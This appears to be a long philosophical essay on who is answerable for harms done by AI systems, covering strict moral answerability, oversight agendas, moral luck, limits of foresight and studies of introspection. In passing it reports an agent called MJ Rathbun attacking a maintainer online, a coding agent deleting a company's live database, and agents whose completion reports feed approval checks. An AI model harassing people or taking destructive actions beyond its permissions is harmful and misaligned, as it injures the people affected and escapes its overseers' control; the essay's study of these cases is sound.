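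Signing for an action does not make the signer the one who did it. A father who promises to pay for any window his daughter breaks will owe the money, but his promise does not make him the one who threw the ball carelessly. Similarly, the general can take on duties to explain, apologise, compensate the victims and resign. It would be a mistake to resent her as if she had ordered the massacre, unless she was reckless to sign, and punishing her might just be scapegoating.

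The idea could still be useful outside the military. If a named executive had to sign before a refund system went live, the widow would at least know whom to write to. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, stayed anonymous.

### Strict moral answerability

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that many people are answerable for a system's harms whether or not they have signed anything. He uses Smith's definition of answerability but adds a new sufficient condition: a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability because it does not require fault, foresight or ill will.

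His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the child's death, and like every driver, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people. The parents therefore have a right to an answer from him. He may only need to say that he did his best and could not prevent it, and sometimes an apology is enough. An eyewitness could also describe the accident, but the parents could not ask the eyewitness to justify himself.

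Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to do what a reason favours, the reason does not "evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's reasons for guarding against accidents outlast the accident. Kiener works out what they now require from what the driver must not do. He must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, since that would wrong the parents further, and he avoids this by answering them. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, and says that it is not a knockdown argument.

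A driver who can show that he was careful escapes blame, so this kind of responsibility differs from strict liability in law, under which evidence of care makes no difference.

Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable for hitting the child, because he thinks people are answerable for what reflects their judgement. Someone answerable for a harm either still endorses their reason for acting, or it makes sense for them to change how they make decisions. The driver had no reason to favour hitting the child, and there is nothing for him to change. Shoemaker also argues that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did, which the driver lacked if he could not have foreseen the accident.

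Kiener accepts that an opportunity is necessary but distinguishes two kinds. A situational opportunity is a chance to respond at the time, for example by braking. A prior opportunity is a chance to take precautions against that type of harm, such as having the brakes serviced. The reasons for having the brakes serviced are the reasons against hitting people, so someone who has them serviced is already responding to those reasons. The driver had only a prior opportunity.

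Shoemaker could reply that the driver used that opportunity well and so has nothing left to answer for. Shoemaker seems to use answerability to pick out failures of judgement that a person should correct, and Kiener to describe what people owe to those they have harmed. Kiener thinks the parents may demand to hear that the driver took care even if they already know it. Kiener's purpose is closer to the widow's. She wants to know why the retailer refused her claim, even if nobody there made a bad decision.

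### The secretary agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies strict moral answerability to AI agents. Its main example is the head of a research group who has an agent handle her correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour, and she would gain nothing from using it if she checked each one. Instead she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must refer a decision to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

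Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a reasonable cause such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. The head of the group cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern, though no single refusal would have revealed it. Her case reverses the problem with premise 3, because she could endorse each action separately without endorsing their combined effect.

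A student who has lost supervision can ask the head of the group for an answer. The head might justify the refusals by showing that other commitments were more urgent. She might offer an excuse, in which she admits that the agenda was defective but explains why she could not reasonably have known. She might also argue that her role did not require her to guard against this harm, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies is true, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. She still has to answer even if she does not know how the agent weighed the requests.

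Baum and colleagues distinguish three cases in which such an agent does harm:

| What went wrong | Who must answer | Is that party to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was adequate and she inspected the agent's work carefully, but it exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen | The head of the group | No |
| She left supervision out of the agenda, or never inspected the agent's work | The head of the group | Yes, unless she has an excuse |
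| The agenda was adequate, but the software did not make the agent follow it | The provider of the software | Only if its answer fails |

The faultless leak is the case in which, according to the gap argument, nobody is responsible. More than one party may have to answer for the same harm, so the head of the group may still have to answer for it even if the provider's software failed.

This account covers individual people. Baum and colleagues say that extending it to institutions, or to systems that several people oversee jointly, would need further work. The account therefore applies more clearly to the retailer's manager than to the retailer.

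### Whether it proves too much

Strict moral answerability comes close to the conclusion of the four-premise argument without relying on the idea of endorsement. Under it, a deployer may have to answer for every harm its system does, if the harm is of a type the deployer had to guard against. This conclusion is still weaker, because it does not cover the system's harmless actions or imply that the harmful ones express the deployer's values. But if careful people are answerable for bad luck, almost everyone might be answerable for almost everything.

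The obligation requirement rules out some of these cases. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a normally careful scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, breaking a glass tube and releasing toxins that kill her colleagues. Some people will call her responsible, meaning that she caused the deaths. By Kiener's condition she is also answerable, because people who work with toxins must guard against releasing them. A visiting electrician who stumbled into the tube with no reason to suspect what was in it would have caused the same deaths but would not have had that obligation. Similarly, the widow's son contributed to the refusal of her claim by ordering the heater in his own name, but he had no duty to guard against errors in a refund system.

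It is less clear what counts as a type of harm. If the type is "harm to others", MJ Rathbun's operator had a duty to guard against any harm the agent might do to anyone. If it is "a coding agent's researched attack on a maintainer", perhaps nobody had such a duty in February 2026. "Harassing people online" is a sensible choice between the two, and it makes the operator answerable, but nothing in the condition itself requires that choice. Tracing had the same problem. Kiener refers to the risks normally associated with an activity, which works well for driving because people have been driving for more than a century. It is less helpful for a new activity, such as letting an agent loose on the internet.

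The causal requirement excludes even fewer people. Kiener counts any contribution, however small, and notes that the dead child's parents may also be answerable for their own conduct. Suppose an engineer writes a small piece of free software for comparing dates, and the refund system is one of thousands of programs that use it. An unusual fault in her software leads the refund system to refuse a valid claim. The engineer contributed to the refusal and arguably had a duty to guard against such faults, so customers of companies she has never heard of could demand answers from her. If answerability extends that far, it can't be very demanding.

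### Moral luck

Two equally careful drivers may take the same road, and only one of them hits and kills a child. If that driver alone must answer for the death, what he owes depends on luck, a problem philosophers call moral luck. Nyholm recounts a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to avoid this problem for self-driving cars. They argue that since all users create the same risk, all should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. That would be a fair way to raise money, but it would not give a dead child's parents an explanation of what happened.

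Baum and colleagues say that their account redistributes moral luck without abolishing it. The main question for the head of the research group becomes whether her agenda happened to anticipate the cases that came up, rather than whether the agent happened to act well on a particular occasion. They deny that this turns bad luck into fault. On their account, she is answerable however things turn out, and luck affects only whether she can justify or excuse what happened. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts a share of luck with it.

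She is answerable for her agenda whatever happens. But if no draft leaks, she has no leak to explain, so luck still affects which harms she must answer for. This is easier to tolerate than luck in punishment, because being answerable may require only that she explain herself honestly.

Luck also matters less when a system makes many decisions. If the refund system's errors are independent, they average 100 a month with a standard deviation of about 10, so the monthly total will almost always be between 70 and 130. Luck affects which customers are wronged but has little effect on how many, so the retailer has about as much to answer for in a lucky month as in an unlucky one. Luck matters more for someone who runs a single agent for a few weeks, whose position is closer to the lorry driver's.

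### An abundance of responsibility

Kiener thinks the difficulty with learning machines is that too many people are responsible for what they do, not that nobody is, as Matthias feared. In one of his examples, Carol designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, its owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the software treats a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither Carol's software nor Dan's tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener holds both Carol and Dan fully answerable for it. Testers, regulators and safety consultants may be answerable as well.

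Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people share it. Someone who contributed little still has a duty to answer, though the duty may be weaker and we may have reason to ask others first. Someone who contributed nothing is not answerable on this ground. If Carol had instead designed a faulty backup system that would have crashed the car, but Dan's settings had crashed it first, only Dan would have to answer.

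With so many people answerable, we lack the means to make everyone answer, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. One way out is for someone to volunteer. David Enoch and Kiener have both argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, as the lorry driver might. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility from nothing. Kiener can now reply that the volunteer was already answerable and is only giving others permission to single them out. The same reply would support a blank check, but only if the signer had contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it.

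Baum and colleagues consider the dilemma manageable because it concerns whom to approach first among people who are all answerable. For refunds, the order is fairly obvious and not arbitrary. The widow bought her heater from the retailer, so she can ask the retailer first, and the retailer can then question whoever supplied the system.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems. One is whether groups can be responsible as groups. The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual seems responsible for it. If the gap is a problem of many hands, listing the many people who are answerable may describe the problem without solving it.

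Others will object that there is nobody to blame. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did but nobody is a fitting target. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports that he excludes the robot itself because it lacks the mental capacities and the sensitivity to moral reasons that would open it to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, and we do not call that a gap. He doubts that people who have a fair practice of answering to one another also need blame, except where the answers reveal a fault, and he challenges those who believe in a gap to explain what else blame would achieve.

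Sparrow argues that if we cannot identify those responsible for war crimes, we cannot prosecute them, and he expects this to have disastrous effects on how armies fight. An officer's honest account of how a robot came to bomb surrendering soldiers is unlikely to deter the next atrocity the way a trial might. But punishing an officer who took every precaution would be unjust, so Sparrow's point is a better argument against deploying the robot than for finding someone to punish.

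The widow needs much less. If the retailer explains the refusal, pays her and stops refusing gift claims, she seems to have little to gain from blaming anyone. The operator did give Shambaugh an answer of sorts, but it was anonymous and did not explain the attack, so he could not easily check it or hold anyone to it.

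## How much a deployer can foresee

Whether a deployer deserves blame for a harm often depends on what they could have foreseen when they switched the system on. Premises 2 and 3 require even more, because it is hard to favour an action for reasons one accepts if one never considered that it might happen. Research on decision-making suggests that people who choose complex systems consider only a small part of what those systems might do, and often don't notice how much they have left out.

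### Choosing what is good enough

Economic theory traditionally assumed that people know every option, can work out where each would lead, and rank all the results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that this leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and that there was no evidence that people made such calculations when a choice was at all complex. His alternative became known as bounded rationality, meaning decision-making with limited information, time, attention and computing power.

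Simon described several ways people simplify a choice. They consider only some of their options, and they sort results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory without ranking them further. They also tend to look at options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one, a procedure he later named satisficing. For example, someone who wants at least $15,000 for a house may accept the first offer above that figure, without waiting to learn whether anyone would have paid $25,000. People raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are scarce.

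A deployer who doesn't examine every possible action isn't necessarily lazy. Simon estimated that the next eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for a clearly good line, he could cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

When several things matter, a satisficer sets a minimum for each. Suppose the retailer's manager wants a refund system that costs less than £2,000 a month, makes fewer errors than the clerks and can start by June. The first two products she looks at fail, so she buys the third, System A, which passes. This procedure doesn't lead her to ask which claims the system gets wrong, so at most she has endorsed the features she checked. If she lowered her minimums after the first two products failed, even those may reflect a tiring search more than her considered view.

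Satisficing guarantees a satisfactory outcome if every possible outcome of the chosen option is satisfactory. But this holds only if the chooser's list of possible outcomes is complete.

*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) argues that designers cannot complete the list for the deployer, because they have to fix a system's rules long before anyone uses it. For example, someone who plans a delivery route by hand usually leaves some slack, which drivers can use as they like. Software that minimises distance removes the slack, and its designers rarely think to include the place where a driver wants to stop for lunch. People who do the work know many such exceptions but cannot turn them all into rules. The paper adds that when designers and users divide the responsibility, each may assume that the other has dealt with a problem. A retailer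 that replaces its clerks is even worse placed, because the clerks were the ones who knew about gifts.

### Failures missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something could go wrong into branches. In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing (recounted in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. One group saw the full tree, which had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six branches. The instructions warned them that the branches probably did not cover everything.

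Students who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "all other problems". They moved only a little of it, and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average did only somewhat better:

| Who saw a shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
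| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

A second study by the same researchers replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail at all. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and identified biased availability as a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Availability is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a fault belongs to sometimes made the estimates worse.

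The experiment resembles what deployers do when they read a vendor's list of risks. If the list for a refund system covers wrong refusals, wrong payments and downtime, a manager will probably assign a small share of failures to "other", and she may also think the system is safer than she would if the list were longer. A false accusation of fraud would then fall into a category she has barely considered. The comparison is limited because the students were estimating proportions for a questionnaire and had nothing at stake. But the mechanics knew about ignition faults from their daily work and still largely overlooked their absence. A manager buying her first refund system has no comparable experience.

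Experts can also be too sure of the risks they do consider. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, and none of the ranges did.

### Rare harms and quiet months

A deployer can also learn about a system by watching it work, but experience is a poor guide to rare events. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half read a description of each gamble, including its odds. The others could press two unmarked buttons as often as they liked, seeing one outcome each time, before making the choice that counted.

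One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took it, compared with 72% of those who had only pressed the buttons. Across the experiment's six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were consistent with people giving a rare outcome too little weight when they learn about it from experience, and five were statistically significant.

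The main reason seems to be that people stop looking too soon. The students typically sampled 15 outcomes per problem, split between the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true frequency would predict. This is partly because small samples are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event, about 392 will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it more than the expected two times.

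Later studies have replicated the gap between description and experience many times. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that the gap was robust but varied with the type of problem, and that small samples were its largest cause.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) recounts a disagreement among researchers about whether small samples fully explain why people give rare events too little weight when they learn from experience. If small samples are the whole explanation, deployers can correct the mistake by running longer trials. But if people also underweight the rare events they do see, a manager could make the same mistake with all the data she needs. Wulff and colleagues found that some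 of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description remained even after researchers had almost eliminated the sampling problem, so longer trials may not be enough.

The experiment counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare. The harms that worry deployers are usually far rarer, so they are even easier to miss. A manager who reads that one claim in 1,000 leads to a false accusation may hesitate to buy the system, while one who has run it for an afternoon without incident may not think about accusations at all.

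### What a thousand clean trials show

A careful retailer would run a proper test. Suppose it tries the system on 1,000 past claims, looking for something worse than an ordinary error, such as accusing an honest customer of fraud, and finds no cases. If p is the true rate of false accusations and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean test is

(1 − p)^1000.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above that. With 10,000 claims a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 false accusations a month, or 360 a year. As a rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

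The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the limit down to one false accusation a month, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean trials, or three months of claims. If the system makes one false accusation in every 10,000 claims, a test of 1,000 will miss the problem about 90% of the time. At that rate, the retailer should expect 12 false accusations in the system's first year.

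These figures also hold only if future claims resemble past ones. If the courier changes the way it records delivery dates, the system may start to treat late parcels as delivered on time, and the deployer could not have discovered this by testing the system on any number of old claims. Customers may also learn which phrases get a claim paid and start using them.

A test can still reveal a lot to someone who looks at the individual errors as well as the total. Among 1,000 typical claims, about ten will concern gifts. System A refuses all ten, eight of them wrongly, and makes about two errors on the other 990. A manager who sees only the total learns that the system makes fewer errors than the clerks. If she spends half an hour reading the ten errors, she will find that most of them involve gifts. The retailer could therefore have foreseen with little effort that the system would refuse the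 widow's claim, while even a careful test would probably have missed a one-in-10,000 accusation.

### The PocketOS database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. This was the live database that the company's service depended on.

A larger sample would not necessarily help anyone foresee such an event. Tests of coding agents mostly measure whether the agent's code works, and developers usually run them where the agent can do no damage. The 3/n rule applies only to situations that the test includes, so a thousand successes in a test without a live database provide no estimate of how often an agent will delete one.

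Cases that nobody considered are also a problem for the weaker claim that a deployer accepted the risk. The retailer knew its system's error rate and decided to accept it. Someone who never imagined that a coding agent might delete the live database made no such decision. At most, they accepted that something might go wrong, which is too vague to count as accepting the loss of all their records.

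A deployer can readily foresee, in general terms, that an agent may delete the wrong records, because any program or employee with the power to delete records may do so. Companies were taking precautions against this long before they had AI agents. A deployer can withhold permission to delete, or keep a copy where the agent cannot reach it. These precautions work regardless of what might lead the agent to delete the records, so the deployer doesn't have to predict the cause.

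### Approving every action

If deployers cannot foresee what a system will do, they could have a person approve each action before it takes effect. Suppose a reviewer reads the widow's file, sees that the heater was a gift and approves the refusal because she thinks it is correct. She has then endorsed that particular refusal, and premise 3 is no longer needed to get from the policy to the action. But the endorsement is hers, and the manager who employs her may disagree with it.

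The first obstacle to reviewing every claim is time. One full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month, which gives her 58 seconds for each of 10,000 monthly claims. That is long enough to compare two dates, but not to ask the widow who had ordered the heater. If a thorough review takes as long as deciding the claim from scratch, it will cost about £4, the same as a clerk's decision. Reviewing every claim would then cost £40,000 a month, slightly more than the £39,000 in running costs that the system saves.

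How much a deployer can foresee also depends on attention. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine checked for faults, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. They caught 82% of its misses when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. They monitored well when it was their only task. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on such complacency in 2010 and concluded that it affects both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

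A refund reviewer might do better than people flying a simulator, since she has only one task. But their sessions lasted half an hour, and she will do her job for months. If the system is right 99% of the time, she will encounter an error about once every hour and a half.

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that when there are enough decisions to review, people will approve some they don't understand, even if nobody is complacent. They discuss companies where AI agents write code, automated checks test it and a human must approve it. If decisions arrive no faster than a person can properly understand them, approval can reflect understanding. If they arrive far faster, reviewers still have the authority to approve, but they rely on signs such as a passing result from the automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar call it a responsibility vacuum when a decision has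 taken effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

If a proper review of a refund takes ten minutes, reviewers have time for only 960 of the 10,000 claims each month. Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding automated checks makes matters worse, because reviewers with no extra time will look at the check results instead of the work itself. When something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the checks, but these rest partly on the agent's own report that it had finished the job. The records don't show whether anyone read the work before approving it.

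Romanchuk and Bondar identify three options for a company when people can't keep up with its automated system's decisions. The company can slow the system down until they can, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system as a whole, or let the system decide and treat the results as the company's liability.

The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how reviewers behave. It assumes that review stops working altogether beyond some threshold, but a reviewer with too many claims could examine every tenth one properly. It also assumes that G can always outgrow H. That is plausible for agents that write code, but the number of refund claims is limited, and the retailer could close the gap by hiring about ten more reviewers. Even if it hires nobody, the vacuum is not complete. Tracing would lead back to the manager who gave one person 10,000 claims to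 review, because she had authority over that arrangement and could understand it by doing simple division.

Data from coding agents suggest that many users stop trying to approve every action. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The figures do not measure how carefully people read the requests they still receive. Turning on automatic approval is also a single choice that covers all the agent's later actions, so the question remains whether that choice endorses each of them.

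Individual approval works better when it covers fewer actions. Suppose the system could pay claims on its own but had to refer each refusal to the reviewer. If it proposed 2,000 refusals a month, she would have almost five minutes for each and a real chance of noticing the gifts.

### Excuse or duty

These limits may excuse the deployer. Nobody can list every situation a system will meet, and it is unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible. Simon distinguished acting rationally with limited knowledge from becoming better informed, and a deployer who chose sensibly with the information available can claim to have done the first. The excuse also helps protect against hindsight. People who have heard about PocketOS can easily imagine a deleted database, so they may overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

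But the excuse covers only what a reasonable effort would have missed. It may cover the one-in-10,000 accusation, but not the gift claims, which the manager would have discovered by reading ten errors. The excuse is also weaker for a deployer who knows that their list of risks is bound to be incomplete, because they can leave a larger margin for the unknown. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment could not have named every missing cause, but doubling their figure for "all other problems" would have brought them close to the right total.

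The opposite conclusion is that known limits create a duty to restrict a system or postpone its use. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend a version of it. A system is opaque if its users cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs. Wood and Rebera write mainly about military commanders, but they intend the argument to apply more widely. Their default is not to deploy an opaque system at all. They make an exception if it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines a process or saves resources, and even then they want human limitations to become limits on deployment:

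- Someone who lacks a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make should not deploy it.
- Someone who understands it only partly should limit where, when and how freely it operates.
- Someone who is tired or inexperienced should wait, if possible, until they can judge properly.
- If someone cannot assess their own limits, a superior should take the decision away from them.

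The exception covers the retailer's system, which is cheaper and more accurate than the clerks. The default therefore does little to stop ordinary commercial deployments, which are restrained mostly by the limits. These limits depend heavily on deployers judging their own understanding accurately, which is hard for people who do not notice what is missing from a list. Wood and Rebera acknowledge such biases and rely on good character, training and superiors to correct them, but the superiors may have the same biases.

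Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs out during the day, and recommend delegating to an opaque system only when a person would otherwise run out of it. Someone who has delegated correctly should therefore finish the day with almost none left. This rule guards against delegating for convenience, but it seems risky where surprises are likely, because a commander with so little judgement left would struggle to notice that the system has gone wrong.

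The two conclusions are compatible, because a deployer may have an excuse for failing to predict a particular harm and still be to blame for giving the system the power to cause it. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, could have required approval for any post that named a person without predicting the attack on Shambaugh.

Restricting a system is often much cheaper than postponing it. If the retailer spends three months collecting 30,000 trials while its clerks keep deciding claims, it gives up £147,000 in savings, including the cost of about 600 additional errors. Customers bear some of those losses, so waiting is not necessarily the cautious choice. The retailer could instead launch the system immediately and have a person read any message that mentions fraud before it goes out. That would cost very little and prevent most false accusations, even if their true rate were the highest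 consistent with the test results.

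## How well people know what they endorse

A deployer who cannot foresee a system's actions may still be able to say why they chose it and, once it has acted, whether they approve. Some tests of endorsement rely on such answers, including the test of whether the retailer would be pleased if its refund errors disappeared. But psychologists have found that people often give mistaken reasons for their choices and sometimes defend choices they never made.

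### Mistaken reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

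In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

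People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Some of the 90 students who watched a short documentary heard a power saw outside the room. Of those, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices using general beliefs about what usually influences a choice. Their explanations are therefore right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. An outsider with the same general beliefs would often give the same explanation. If this applies to deployers, a manager's account of why she bought a refund system may be little more accurate than a colleague's guess.

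The stocking study is weak evidence about managers, however. The stockings were identical, so participants had no good reason to prefer any of them, and the choice had no consequences. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly cannot report, and that several related experiments used unsuitable statistical tests.

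*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper may know that she compared several pairs of stockings and judged one to be the softest, without knowing that its position made it seem softer. Likewise, a manager may correctly report that she compared error rates and costs, without realising that System A appealed to her partly because she saw it last. Her report would be accurate but incomplete. It would be good enough if we wanted to know which reasons she accepted, but not if we wanted to know what caused her choice.

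### Defending a choice that somebody else made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to check individual reports. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

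The participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26% if we include those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Their explanations of the swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Researchers have since replicated it in several domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

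Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions, because a preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a considered value. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a hidden paper slip had reversed two of the statements. If someone had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale, the page might now show them agreeing that it should be permitted.

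Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest. People caught more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly with the particular statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Politically active participants were more likely to notice reversals about current issues. According to the philosopher John Doris, who discusses the experiment, 53% of the participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position.

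It is unclear how many of these people were unaware of the change. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues repeated the choice experiment on a computer with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen when someone is surprised. The pupils widened when the computer showed the wrong picture, whether or not the participants reported a mistake. Many participants had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people hesitate to report a mismatch more often than they fail to detect it.

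That conclusion may be too strong. A wider pupil shows that the brain registered something unexpected, but the person may not have consciously recognised the swap. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had any trials where they didn't report the swap either at the time or afterwards, so there was little data on the people most likely to have been unaware. The results are a good reason to doubt the low detection rates in earlier studies. They give less reason to trust people's explanations, because someone who knowingly defends a choice they never made is also giving a false account of it. A manager facing her employer's lawyers has more reason to go along with a mistake than a laboratory volunteer does.

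### Predicted feelings and constructed preferences

People also make mistakes about how they will feel, which psychologists study as affective forecasting. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after a tenure decision. They expected to be much happier if they got tenure than if they didn't. Among academics who had already received a decision, those who got tenure and those who were denied it reported much more similar levels of happiness.

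Critics led by Linda Levine argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from how researchers ask the questions. People who predict how happy an event will make them tend to think about their feelings towards that event. Researchers then ask other people how happy they are in general, when they may be thinking about something else. Predictions are more accurate when both questions are about the event. Gilbert and his colleague Timothy Wilson disputed this reanalysis, so the size of the error remains uncertain.

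An experiment by Gilbert and Jane Ebert is closer to a deployer's position. Photography students chose one of their own prints to keep, and only some could exchange it later. Those who could ended up liking their print less, and people asked to predict their feelings did not expect this. A deployer can withdraw a system, so their approval may also be less stable than they expect, though a refund system is very different from a treasured photograph.

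In some cases, people may have no settled preference to report. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

When people had to choose between two bets, they often picked the safer one, but they tended to put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose a bet, but start from the amount they could win when they price it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but found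 the same pattern with real money.

Another well-known experiment suggests that irrelevant numbers can affect what people are willing to pay. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered considerably more. Schilbach's economics lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (2020) pairs this experiment with Nisbett and Wilson's work. Attempts to repeat the experiment with other groups found much weaker effects, so the reversals between choosing and pricing are better evidence that people construct some preferences while answering questions about them.

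Constructing a preference when asked is a different problem from giving mistaken reasons for one. The shopper who preferred the stockings on the right had a preference but was wrong about its cause. Someone who chooses one of two bets but puts a higher price on the other may have had no preference between them until somebody asked.

### Asking a deployer

So the way we ask a deployer what she values, before the system starts work, can affect her answer. Suppose a manager compares a refund system that will almost certainly save a little money with one that might save a lot. If she has to choose one on her company's purchasing form, she may pick the first and write that she values reliability. If she has to state how much each is worth, she may put a higher figure on the second, which suggests that she values large savings. Both answers may be honest, but the form helped to produce the attitude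 it was meant to record.

She may also sincerely predict that wrong refusals will bother her enough that she will correct them. If she gets used to the errors after a few months, she will have been wrong about a feeling her plan depended on.

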